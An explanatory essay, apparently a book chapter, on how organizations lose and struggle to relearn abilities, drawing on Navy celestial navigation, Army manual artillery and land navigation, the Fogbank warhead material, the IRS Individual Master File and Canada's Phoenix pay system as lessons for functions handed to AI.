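The Navy gave up celestial navigation in stages. In the mid-1990s it stopped inspecting ships for the skill and dropped it from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. It ended training across the fleet in 2006.

Accounts differ on when the Naval Academy, one of the Navy's main sources of new officers, dropped the subject. The Los Angeles Times gives 1998. A review panel had judged the required course outdated, and the academy's superintendent consulted ship commanders before replacing it with lessons on computer navigation. The Navy's account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), gives 2006. Both dates could be right if the academy cut the full course in 1998 and any remaining lessons on the subject in 2006.

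GPS made the sextant seem unnecessary, and the electronic chart system that came with it took time to learn. In Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), Rear Admiral Michael White, who ran the Navy's training, explains that the Navy did not have "infinite training time". The electronic systems later became easier to use and needed less training.

By then the Navy was worried about jamming and hacking. White also wanted officers to understand the basics so that they would not follow a screen blindly. Investigators had partly blamed problems with electronic navigation for a Navy ship running aground. Arneson adds that electrical faults and satellite malfunctions can also leave a ship without GPS, and that an enemy is not the most likely cause.

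| Group | Training ended | Training resumed | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' navigators and their assistants | 2006 | 2011 | 26 hours, with sextant practice |
| Naval Academy students | 1998 or 2006 | 2015 | 3 hours, mostly theory |
| Officer trainees at other universities | 2000 | 2015, as a trial at three units | A short survey |
| Enlisted quartermasters | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | Advanced course, with sextant practice |

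The academy's three hours of celestial navigation are part of a broader navigation course. An academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, that students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. Some did handle one, and HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* describes a student who was surprised by how heavy it felt. Nearly 600 students a year also saw the method used on summer training cruises. Three hours of slides, homework and tests are not enough to train a navigator, and the academy did not expect them to be. Only the longer course at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, covered the whole method, from taking a sight to plotting the ship's position.

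### Why it was cheap to bring back

The Navy had lost less of its ability to teach celestial navigation than it seemed. The academy taught from an existing textbook, *Dutton's Nautical Navigation*, and still had its sextants, although collectors and yacht owners had asked for them when the course ended in 1998. Yacht owners also sustained a small market for new sextants.

A few people still knew celestial navigation. Master Chief James Fox was the only quartermaster on the USS Bonhomme Richard who had learned it in a classroom, in 1991, and he kept teaching it to his juniors after the Navy dropped it. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian cargo ships, had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors gave the Naval Academy his materials. A retired captain, Terry Carraway, had started a volunteer foundation to keep the skill alive, but it closed in 2002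 because, as he told the Los Angeles Times, "The old celestial navigators all passed away."

The timing helped the Navy bring back celestial navigation, because officers and sailors who had trained in the 1990s were still serving. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* quotes Rogers as saying that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching the method, so its new lieutenants had never learned it, which makes them cases of never-skilling. After a 30-year gap, almost everyone who had learned it would have retired.

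Celestial navigation is also an unusually good fallback because its geometry never changes and the navigator needs almost no current operational information. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had to catch up with seven years of tax law, and Norsk Hydro's workers could not make parts without knowing what customers had ordered. A navigator who has lost track of the ship's position can work it out again by observing the sky.

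In September 2016 the destroyer USS Benfold sailed 1,341 miles from Japan to Guam by sextant. Its commander, Justin Harts, had challenged four Merchant Marine Academy students and the ship's quartermasters to navigate without GPS or the ship's inertial navigation, which tracks position from the ship's own movements. On the first night they fixed the ship's position to within five nautical miles of the GPS reading, and they never strayed more than four miles from their route. Someone on board was evidently still checking GPS, so the ship was in little danger. The voyage is also better evidence of the Merchant Marine Academy's training than of the Navy's, since Harts admitted that he was too rusty to teach celestial navigation himself.

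### What the new courses left out

When Fox joined his first ship in 1991, its early GPS equipment gave a position only every eight to ten hours. Between readings, the crew navigated by the stars and by estimating their course and speed, so they practiced by doing their job. Modern receivers update constantly, so no one on board needs to use a sextant. Sailors who relearn the method in a course don't get that daily practice.

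The U.S. Navy has since brought back some celestial navigation. The commander of its surface ships now requires crews to practice it whenever they cross open ocean, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The course for ships' navigators, which also covers modern systems, grew from four weeks to five in 2015, as the Navy reported at the time, and to seven after 2025. An instructor credits the longer course with a 17 percent rise in pass rates among enlisted sailors, although better-prepared students could also explain the rise.

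Even a perfect navigator with a sextant would replace only part of what GPS does. Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer, told Michigan Public that the US military also uses GPS to synchronize all its operations.

### Artillery

To hit a target they cannot see, artillery crews need to know which way to point the gun and how high to raise the barrel. Soldiers used to calculate this with charts, pins and protractors, but a computer system now does it much faster. In *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*, Sheftick (2019) reports that the US Army's artillery school began cutting back the manual method about ten years earlier, once the computer worked well in all situations.

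Electronic warfare then shut down such systems in Crimea and Ukraine, while cyberattacks disabled automation at civilian companies. From about 2018 the school put manual work back into all its courses, from training for new soldiers to the course for colonels about to take command. New fire-control students now start with maps and the mathematics of firing, and move on to the computer only when instructors are satisfied that they understand the basics. Field exercises include switching to the manual method when the computer goes down.

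This goes further than the Naval Academy's three hours, probably because infantry under fire cannot wait for the computer to come back. But the training was easy to restore for similar reasons. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* sets out the calculations step by step, and at least one of the school's instructors had joined the Army before it had digital systems. The school's assistant commandant said that soldiers also became more proficient overall because they understood how everything fitted together. That is his impression, and Sheftick gives no test results.

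### Map and compass

The Army has dropped map-and-compass navigation from its course for new sergeants at least twice. The subject was back in an earlier version of the course by April 2013, when a student took the land navigation test described in a caption in JBER's *NCO Academy prepares Army leaders for the modern fight*. In 2018 the Army removed it again to make room for classroom instruction, assuming that soldiers' own units would teach it.

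By 2022 the Army had decided to bring back land navigation, and *Land Navigation Is Coming Back to the Army's Basic Leader Course* (2022) quotes a commandant who gave GPS jamming as a reason. In a trial at three schools, roughly half the students failed that part of the course. According to Smith (2024), in *Return to Land Navigation Training*, staff also had to write a curriculum and scout training areas, and instructors had to be certified before they could teach. Students carried GPS trackers so that nobody would get lost.

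In August 2024 a class at Fort Bliss, Texas, became the first there to complete the restored course without using GPS to navigate. *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024) reports a 98 percent success rate, but the students worked in teams, so some may have relied on a teammate. An instructor said that some students could not plot a point on a map and others had forgotten how.

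Active-duty soldiers are supposed to train in land navigation every year, and reservists every two years. Even if units kept to this schedule, soldiers would lose most of their gains in accuracy within a year if navigation fades at the average rate for physical skills. Many units probably did not keep to it. Smith mentions difficulties with training schedules as one reason the subject had to return to the course. Requiring refresher training does little if nobody tests whether soldiers can still navigate afterward.

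### Jamming up to 2026

Interference with satellite signals is now routine in parts of Europe. In June 2025 Sweden's maritime authority warned of interference across large parts of the Baltic Sea, and German naval units reported long outages during exercises, according to Schmidt's *Sjöfartsverket warns of extensive GPS interference in the Baltic Sea* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses electronic warfare to jam GPS in Baltic* (2026) says some civilian ships have had to go back to traditional navigation.

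*US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, December 2026) reported that the US Army was putting new emphasis on basic soldiering skills because troops might have neither GPS nor radio. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong study in which researchers are looking for subtler losses, using virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids.

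But jamming also gives militaries a reason to buy better machines. *Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech* (Demarest, 2023) describes how the war spurred the Army's work on new equipment. A Navy research center has shown that a drone can navigate and land on a ship without GPS or a pilot, according to Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). If such systems become reliable enough, navies could drop the sextant a second time, with more justification than the first.

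### Who pays for a fallback without an enemy

Militaries can justify paying for a fallback more easily because they have enemies. When GPS is jammed during an exercise, commanders are reminded why they need one. A fallback also makes jamming less useful, because an enemy gains little by cutting off GPS to a ship that can navigate without it. A city that has handed its benefit payments to software has no opponent regularly trying to stop them, so after ten years without a failure, the budget for training staff to make the payments themselves looks like waste.

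Even so, having an enemy was not enough to keep these skills on the timetable. The Navy has always had to plan for one, yet it dropped celestial navigation. The Army removed map-and-compass work from its sergeants' course in 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea and at about the time its artillery school was bringing back manual methods because of electronic warfare there. Each service wanted the classroom hours for something else. A threat seems to keep a skill in the curriculum only when the people who plan the courses have that threat in mind.

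Civilian shipping now shares some of this motive. Liubarets (2024) argues in *Celestial Navigation as the Emergency GNSS Backup* that merchant ships should have the sextant as an emergency backup in the open sea, and Leclerc (2026) treats it as a possible defense against attacks on satellite positioning. Britain and France also plan a ground-based radio system, eLoran. According to a note published with Bunting's *Russian submarines and GPS jamming* (2026), eLoran will not serve the Baltic unless other countries join.

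Some of the benefits don't depend on an enemy. A navigation instructor quoted by the U.S. Department of War says that people who start with the manual methods can tell when the computer's display looks wrong. An artillery instructor told Sheftick that soldiers who don't understand the chart won't understand what the automated system is doing for them. If the instructors are right, an accounting firm or a hospital would gain from unaided practice even if its software never failed, though nobody in these cases measured the effect.

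The Merchant Marine Academy is probably the more useful precedent for civilian functions. It kept teaching the sextant while the Navy saw no need for it, because its students had to master it to become ships' officers. Regulators could set a similar condition for other professions, giving students a reason to learn the skill even if no one expects an attack.

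## Relearning how to make a nuclear warhead material

The US Navy could easily bring back the sextant because it still had a textbook, the instruments and a few people who knew the method. The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads had much less to work with when it needed to make a material called Fogbank again. Fogbank's composition remains secret, but much is public about how the agency stopped making it and struggled to restart.

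No machine took over this work. Production simply ended, so the case is about what happens to an ability when nobody uses it.

### Closing the plant and starting again

Workers at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop production and dismantle the facility, which was reasonable because nobody was yet planning to refurbish the warheads that used it. The United States then chose to keep its old warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years instead of designing new ones. By 2000 it needed Fogbank for a planned refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles.

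*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how Fogbank was made. Almost everyone with expertise in production had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived. NNSA knew all this, ranked Fogbank among the program's highest risks, and planned three precautions.

| Precaution | What happened |
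|---|---|
| Open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | It opened about a year late |
| Practice in the pilot plant during construction | Funds ran out in 2003; work resumed in 2004, but NNSA did less than it had planned |
| Develop a substitute material | NNSA dropped the idea at the start and returned to it only in 2007 |

Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment, and then argued with NNSA over which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead program had no authority over the construction and so could not settle the argument. Money meant for the pilot plant went to other warheads.

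NNSA dropped the substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again". (The head of Southern Company made much the same assumption about running the power grid by hand.) The Navy also preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way.

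In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, in an effort it called "Code Blue", but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace aging parts in its existing warheads.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, about 2 percent of the program's estimated cost. Fixing Fogbank production cost $22 million, and the substitute cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly factory on standby during the year of delay caused by the Fogbank problem, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished W76s to assemble.

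During the same period, NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, which needed a plastic that the agency no longer made. NNSA failed to produce a replacement, but took the old plastic from other bombs it was dismantling. A stock of finished goods can keep an organization going for a while after it loses the ability to make them. Most of the work that people hand to AI, such as diagnosing patients, can't be done in advance and stored.

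### What the original makers had not known

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for designing the W76's nuclear explosives package, later explained the problem in an article titled *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original process had a feature that affected the quality of the finished material, but nobody had documented, tested or deliberately controlled it. The new process changed this feature, and the material got worse. Once the new team understood the cause, it could control the feature.

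Even complete, accurate records would therefore not have been enough, because the original makers could write down only what they knew. The retired staff probably could not have named the missing feature either, though they could have helped with much else. Their process had worked because they kept doing it in the same way. People can rely on part of a routine without understanding it, and may discover this only when they try to restart it. The same can happen with old computer code, and an AI system may work in ways that no person ever knew.

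Better records would still have saved some effort. At the now-closed Rocky Flats plant, by contrast, workers built thousands of plutonium warhead cores and documented every process in detail (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory says those records lead to better decisions today. That is its own assessment, and the records are helping people who still work in the field, which is easier than teaching newcomers from paper alone.

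### Lost knowledge or poor management

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe and that anyone starting to produce such a complex material should expect trouble, but it conceded that the retirements had made the job harder.

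Others mainly blamed the agency's management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argues from GAO's findings that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much as missing staff or old buildings. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further, concluding from the Los Alamos article that NNSA only had to give the problem some emphasis. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Code Blue, which heavily emphasized the problem and still missed the deadline.

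Everyone in this dispute had a stake in it. NNSA was defending its reputation. Some people cited Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads, and the two campaign groups were arguing against them.

Judging by the dates, poor management probably explains why the warhead was late, while the loss of knowledge helps explain why NNSA needed so long to relearn the process. NNSA had estimated that perfecting the process would take two years of trial production. The new plant opened in about March 2006, and the agency was making Fogbank successfully by spring 2008, roughly two years later. GAO also points out that the plant's late opening matches the program's one-year delay almost exactly. Without the emergency effort, though, the work might have taken longer than NNSA had estimated.

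The poor management was also partly due to lost ability. The organization had not built a factory for 30 years, so it was out of practice at that as well as at making Fogbank.

For functions handed to AI, each explanation suggests a different precaution. If lost knowledge was the main problem, an organization should record how its people do the work and stay in touch with them after they leave. If management was to blame, good records won't be enough for an organization that starts late or puts nobody in charge. The organization also needs to protect the funding for its precautions. NNSA's pilot plant lost its funding to more urgent programs, much as training at the Finnish accounting firm gave way to everyday work.

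NNSA's own explanation, that trouble is normal whenever complex work restarts, is in some ways the least reassuring. If it is right, even a well-run organization with good records has to expect a period of poor results. NNSA could tolerate this because the old warheads stayed in service while it learned. A hospital that took back the reading of scans from AI could not spend two years misreading them, so it would need to keep the AI running alongside its doctors, or have the doctors keep reading some scans all along.

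### Laser builders who could not work from papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied the same problem among scientists trying to copy a working device. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

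Someone who had already built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in personal contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. A first visit was often not enough, and the builders had to call or go back after their own attempts failed.

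Some of the gaps in the written instructions were deliberate, because the scientists were competing. One at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always proves you have built something without giving anyone else enough detail to build it. Several admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss something important.

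Other gaps arose because the experts did not fully understand their own device. One scientist recognized that another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. He said he saw this only because of his previous experience. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

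Instructions can also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not manage it. Meanwhile, another laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had made a working laser using lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

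The study covers only a few laboratories and one new device, and the early articles were mostly claims to have built it first. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, which one American laboratory was trying to follow. The laboratory first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call it changed the electrode material. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work, and he does not claim that building one from written instructions alone is impossible.

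All these laboratories could call someone who had a working laser, but by the time an organization wants to take a function back from AI, there may be nobody left to ask how it was done.

### Whether people could uninvent nuclear weapons

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi question the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but they argue that building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which can die with the people who have it. If everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them back might have to reinvent them, even with the old diagrams.

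Part of their evidence comes from the wartime American bomb project. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

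MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not replace human judgment. There were at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and key people were leaving. The designers had a motive to stress their judgment, because they said nuclear tests had formed it and many of them opposed a test ban. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

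Their third line of evidence is how long other countries took. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed but still had no bomb in 1991, and a shortage of skilled people was one of its main problems.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb and presumably brought some tacit knowledge home. All these countries had to produce the nuclear material and design a weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid. And three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic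 to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than it had.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the main objections to their argument themselves. Anyone reinventing the bomb would know that it can be done, which the first inventors did not. The Soviet Union made only a modest effort until 1945, when the American bombs showed that it was possible and the work became a top priority. Later builders can also buy computers and other equipment that the pioneers lacked or had to make themselves, and related industries such as nuclear power preserve some of the necessary skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore expect reinvention to be easier than the original invention, but still harder than copying. They also cannot rule out that someone willing to take shortcuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

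Fogbank supports this more modest version of the claim. Following the old process did not work, and the new team had to discover something the first one never knew. But the gap was much shorter than two generations, NNSA knew the material could be made, and it succeeded. Better computing also helped, because models that were not good enough to assess a substitute in 2000 had improved enough by 2007 for NNSA to start developing one.

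Some of these advantages would also help people take functions back from AI. People will know that they can run a payroll or read an X-ray, since they did both for decades. If they still trust AI, it could help them relearn the work by explaining old records or checking their first attempts. They will have less reassurance about work that AI systems developed themselves, since no earlier workers will have shown that people can do it.

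Some writers on disarmament want this kind of knowledge to be lost permanently. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means dismantling a whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions, and letting its tacit knowledge erode. An organization that gives a function to AI, closes its training program and lets its experienced staff go does much the same thing, usually unintentionally.

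## Government computer systems that could not be retired or reversed

The people who first made Fogbank left few records of how they did it. By contrast, a program's code is a complete record of what the program does, but it is useful only to people who can read it. The US tax agency still depends on a program from the 1960s, written in languages that few of its newer staff know, and has been trying to replace it for decades. Before its new payroll software worked, Canada's government cut the jobs of people who knew how to pay its staff.

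### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File (IMF). The IMF is a legacy system, an old computer system that an organization still depends on and finds hard to replace or understand. It runs nightly on an IBM mainframe, checking new returns, payments and corrections, posting them to the right accounts and analyzing the result (IRS privacy assessment, 2026). Other systems then use its output for refunds and notices. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that virtually every other IRS system depends on the IMF directly or indirectly.

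Programmers wrote the IMF in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and in assembly language, which is much harder to follow. In COBOL, an instruction to subtract a payment from a balance reads almost like an English sentence. In assembly, the programmer tells the processor to fetch the number at one location, fetch another, subtract, and store the result. Someone reading those steps can't tell that the numbers are a payment and a balance unless somebody left a note.

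A data dictionary, which lists what each piece of stored data means, would help a newcomer. In the 2026 assessment, the IRS answered "No" when asked whether the IMF had one on file, but this may only mean that nobody attached it to the form.

### Replacement plans and missed dates

The IRS has run modernization projects since the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*. Between 1999 and 2002 it launched several more, including the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), which it intended to replace the Individual Master File (IMF). A GAO official called CADE the "linchpin modernization project" in testimony to Congress in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The IRS abandoned CADE in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, and started again with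 CADE 2. The target dates have moved several times since.

| Date | State of the plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | CADE 2 under way | 2014 for a key stage, later 2023 |
| 2021 | Full replacement of the IMF planned | 2030 |
| January 2023 | Two essential projects suspended | Unknown |
| September 2024 | Full replacement planned again | Fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | Modernization programs paused | Under review |

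The 2023 suspension happened because the IRS moved staff to work it considered more urgent, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*. Even the 2028 date was optimistic by the agency's internal projections, as Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) reported.

Between 2009 and September 2024, the IRS spent $2 billion on replacing the Individual Master File (IMF). Some observers blame the delays on a shortage of money, which is probably part of the explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Chronic IRS Underfunding Makes Modernization Nearly Impossible* reports that the agency spent $1.3 billion of its modernization funds on running and maintaining its existing technology. But money was not the limit in fiscal year 2024. According to GAO's figures, the IMF program spent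 only $267 million of the $338 million it had planned to spend that year, because of contract changes, unused labor and work that slipped into the next year.

### Copying a program that few people can read

In April 2016 the IRS began rewriting two of its Individual Master File (IMF) programs in Java, a modern language. These programs do the core work of posting transactions and settling accounts, and they are the most complex of those that process individual taxes. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the project's history.

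The new engine's output had to match the old system's, so the team ran large volumes of data through both and compared the results. A mismatch could mean that the Java code was wrong or that the IMF had a problem in its logic or data, or it could be harmless. Someone had to understand the old program well enough to decide which.

Tax law is public, but it leaves many details open, such as how a program should store a corrected return. Programmers settled these details over the decades, and in many cases the code may be the only record of their decisions. The IRS now has to recover those decisions, a task it calls "logic harvesting" in one part of the project. The Fogbank team likewise had to discover a feature of the original process that nobody had written down.

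The IRS also needs the copy to be extremely accurate. It serves about 163 million individual taxpayers, so a rewrite that handled 99.9 percent of them correctly would still make mistakes for 163,000 people. The new engine also has to finish each run on time. In October 2023 it was taking 4.6 hours to do work that it had to complete in three. The team fixed this by giving it four sections of the mainframe instead of two.

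The IRS cannot stop the Individual Master File (IMF) while it moves to a replacement, so the safest approach is to run both systems in parallel for a while. The agency originally wanted the new engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before parallel running began in April 2024. When the team realized it would miss this goal, the chief information officer agreed to start anyway and fix defects along the way, to keep the January 2025 launch date.

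Under this plan, the two systems would have run in parallel for about eight months, but not during the busiest part of the tax filing season. The engine's first peak season would have been in live use, with the IMF as a backup. The IRS eventually decided to wait until after the 2025 filing season, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The delay was expensive, but it seems prudent for a system that pays out so many refunds.

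The tax rules the engine has to apply also keep changing, because Congress changes the law and some amounts rise with inflation every year. Until the IRS switches off an old program, programmers have to build each relevant change into both that program and its replacement before the next filing season starts.

### Fewer people who know the old code

The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* acknowledges that incoming staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the agency's old programming languages and data structures. The employees who do know them are already eligible to retire. In 2018, GAO had warned of a shortage of staff with critical skills.

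The agency then lost many more people, shrinking from about 103,000 employees to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025). Hill, then TIGTA's acting inspector general, puts the loss among IT staff at about 25 percent. TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS also placed 48 senior IT employees on leave and disbanded the office that oversaw its modernization. These figures don't show how many of the people who left could read the IMF's code, but the agency was already short of people who could.

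In April 2025 the IRS also changed its definition of a legacy system. The old definition covered any system that was at least 25 years old, used an obsolete programming language or had no vendor support. About half of the agency's more than 700 business systems met it. The new definition is based on business outcomes and how well a system fits the agency's mission. This is reasonable in that an old program may still do its job well, but it could shorten the list of legacy systems without making any system easier to understand.

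### Where the replacement stands

Work on the IMF continued after the pause in March 2025. According to the IRS, the new engine has been running in production since mid-2025. The agency has also converted old code to Java for several of the steps that prepare transactions for posting. Its plans for 2026 and 2027 still list other parts of the system for translation out of assembly. The IMF was still running nightly in May 2026. Brookings' *Modernization and technology* notes that the IRS has not published the details of its new modernization plan, so outsiders have little basis for judging when the work will finish.

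The IRS is therefore replacing the IMF piece by piece while the rest keeps running. A later stage is meant to replace nightly batches with real-time processing, so programmers cannot simply reproduce the old system's behavior.

People could not realistically do this work by hand. If a clerk could process 20 taxpayers' accounts a day for 230 days a year, the IRS would need about 35,000 clerks to cover 163 million taxpayers. That is almost half the number of people it employed in May 2025. The clerks would also need somewhere to keep the accounts. For a function this large, fallback capacity mostly means having people who can change, repair or replace the system.

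### The call for COBOL programmers in 2020

In the spring of 2020, American states discovered how much they depended on people who knew COBOL, an old programming language. The pandemic closed businesses, and new claims for unemployment benefits rose from roughly 200,000 a week to around six million. Congress also added $600 a week to the benefits and extended them to the self-employed, so states had to change their rules as well as handle more claims. On April 4, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's benefit system ran on old mainframes.

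A programmer can learn COBOL much faster than assembly, and IBM soon offered free training. But a newcomer who knows the language still doesn't know how New Jersey's program calculates a benefit or which other programs a change might break. Experienced staff could explain this, but they were dealing with the emergency, a problem hospitals also have when they are forced back to paper.

COBOL may have been blamed too much. The historian Mar Hicks argued later that year that much of the trouble in New Jersey came from the newer website where people applied, which used Java, a more modern language. If so, replacing the COBOL would not have fixed the state's immediate problem.

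The IRS also had trouble adapting to emergency laws. Hill recounts that the agency took 12 months to start processing businesses' claims for certain pandemic tax credits because it lacked updated programming and guidance. The old systems kept running, but the agency could not change them quickly enough.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 Canada's federal government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The old software depended on pay advisers, specialists who processed pay, advised employees and corrected errors. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes how the government changed the software and the workforce together. The government moved pay work for 46 departments to a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and hired IBM to help adapt a commercial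 payroll program, which was named Phoenix.

The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer advisers. It planned to eliminate about 1,200 adviser positions in the departments and create 550 positions in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. The other 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisers. Many of the experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi, so many of the staff there were new to the job.

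The savings depended on how many employees' files each adviser could handle. The last column below shows how many advisers the 184,000 files intended for Miramichi would have required at each rate.

| Situation | Files per adviser | Advisers needed |
|---|---|---|
| In the departments, before the move | 184 | 1,000 |
| Expected in Miramichi with the old software | 200 | 920 |
| Expected in Miramichi with Phoenix | 400 | 460 |
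| Actual in Miramichi, July 2015 | 150 | 1,227 |

By July 2015 the government knew that its advisers were processing less work than before the move to Miramichi. At their actual rate, the 460 advisers could handle about 69,000 files, but they already had 92,000 and were due to receive another 92,000 when Phoenix launched. Handling all of these files would have required slightly more advisers than the number of positions the plan eliminated. The executives in charge of the project did not lower their expectations or hire more people.

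IBM estimated in 2012 that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Phoenix executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the one that handled retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. They found that 30 were missing and that a fifth of the rest had failed testing and had not been retested.

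The executives had several chances to stop the launch. In June 2015 they canceled a trial with a single department because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch. In early 2016, 14 departments and agencies raised serious concerns. The consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements and keeping the old system running in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before they launched Phoenix for 34 departments on February 24, 2016. The other 67 followed on April 21.

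The auditors found errors in the April 2017 paychecks of about 51 percent of the employees they checked, up from 30 percent a year earlier. By the end of June 2017, the government had yet to correct more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments. It also had more than 494,500 outstanding requests for changes or corrections, about 1.7 for each of the 290,000 employees.

The government set up satellite pay centers and added staff. The auditors sent questionnaires to 740 pay workers there and in Miramichi, compared with the 460 advisers in the original plan. Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars by the 2018 report and well over C$3 billion by 2025, more than 40 years of the savings it had promised. In 2025 the government chose software from Dayforce as the basis for a replacement and moved to a final stage of building and testing, but it had to keep using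 Phoenix to pay people in the meantime.

### Why Canada could not go back

In January 2016, before they launched Phoenix, officials told the heads of other departments that they did not have enough money or pay advisers to keep the old system running while they waited. Going back to it later would have required the same money and people.

Restoring the old software would not have solved the problem on its own. Unanswered pay requests were building up in Miramichi before Phoenix arrived, because the new advisers could not keep up even when using the old system. The government would have had to rehire experienced advisers or wait for the new ones to learn. It would also have had to transfer every change made since the launch back into the old system. Many of those records were wrong, so staff would have had to correct them first, and they were already failing to finish that work.

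Turning back would probably have cost the least between the two launches, when 67 departments and agencies were still using the old system. The executives had planned to leave seven months between the launches but shortened the gap to two months to save money or time, which left the government little time to learn from the first group before the second joined.

The emergency plan also gave the department almost no way to return to the old system. It finished the plan less than two weeks before the first launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix kept running while staff dealt with the problem.

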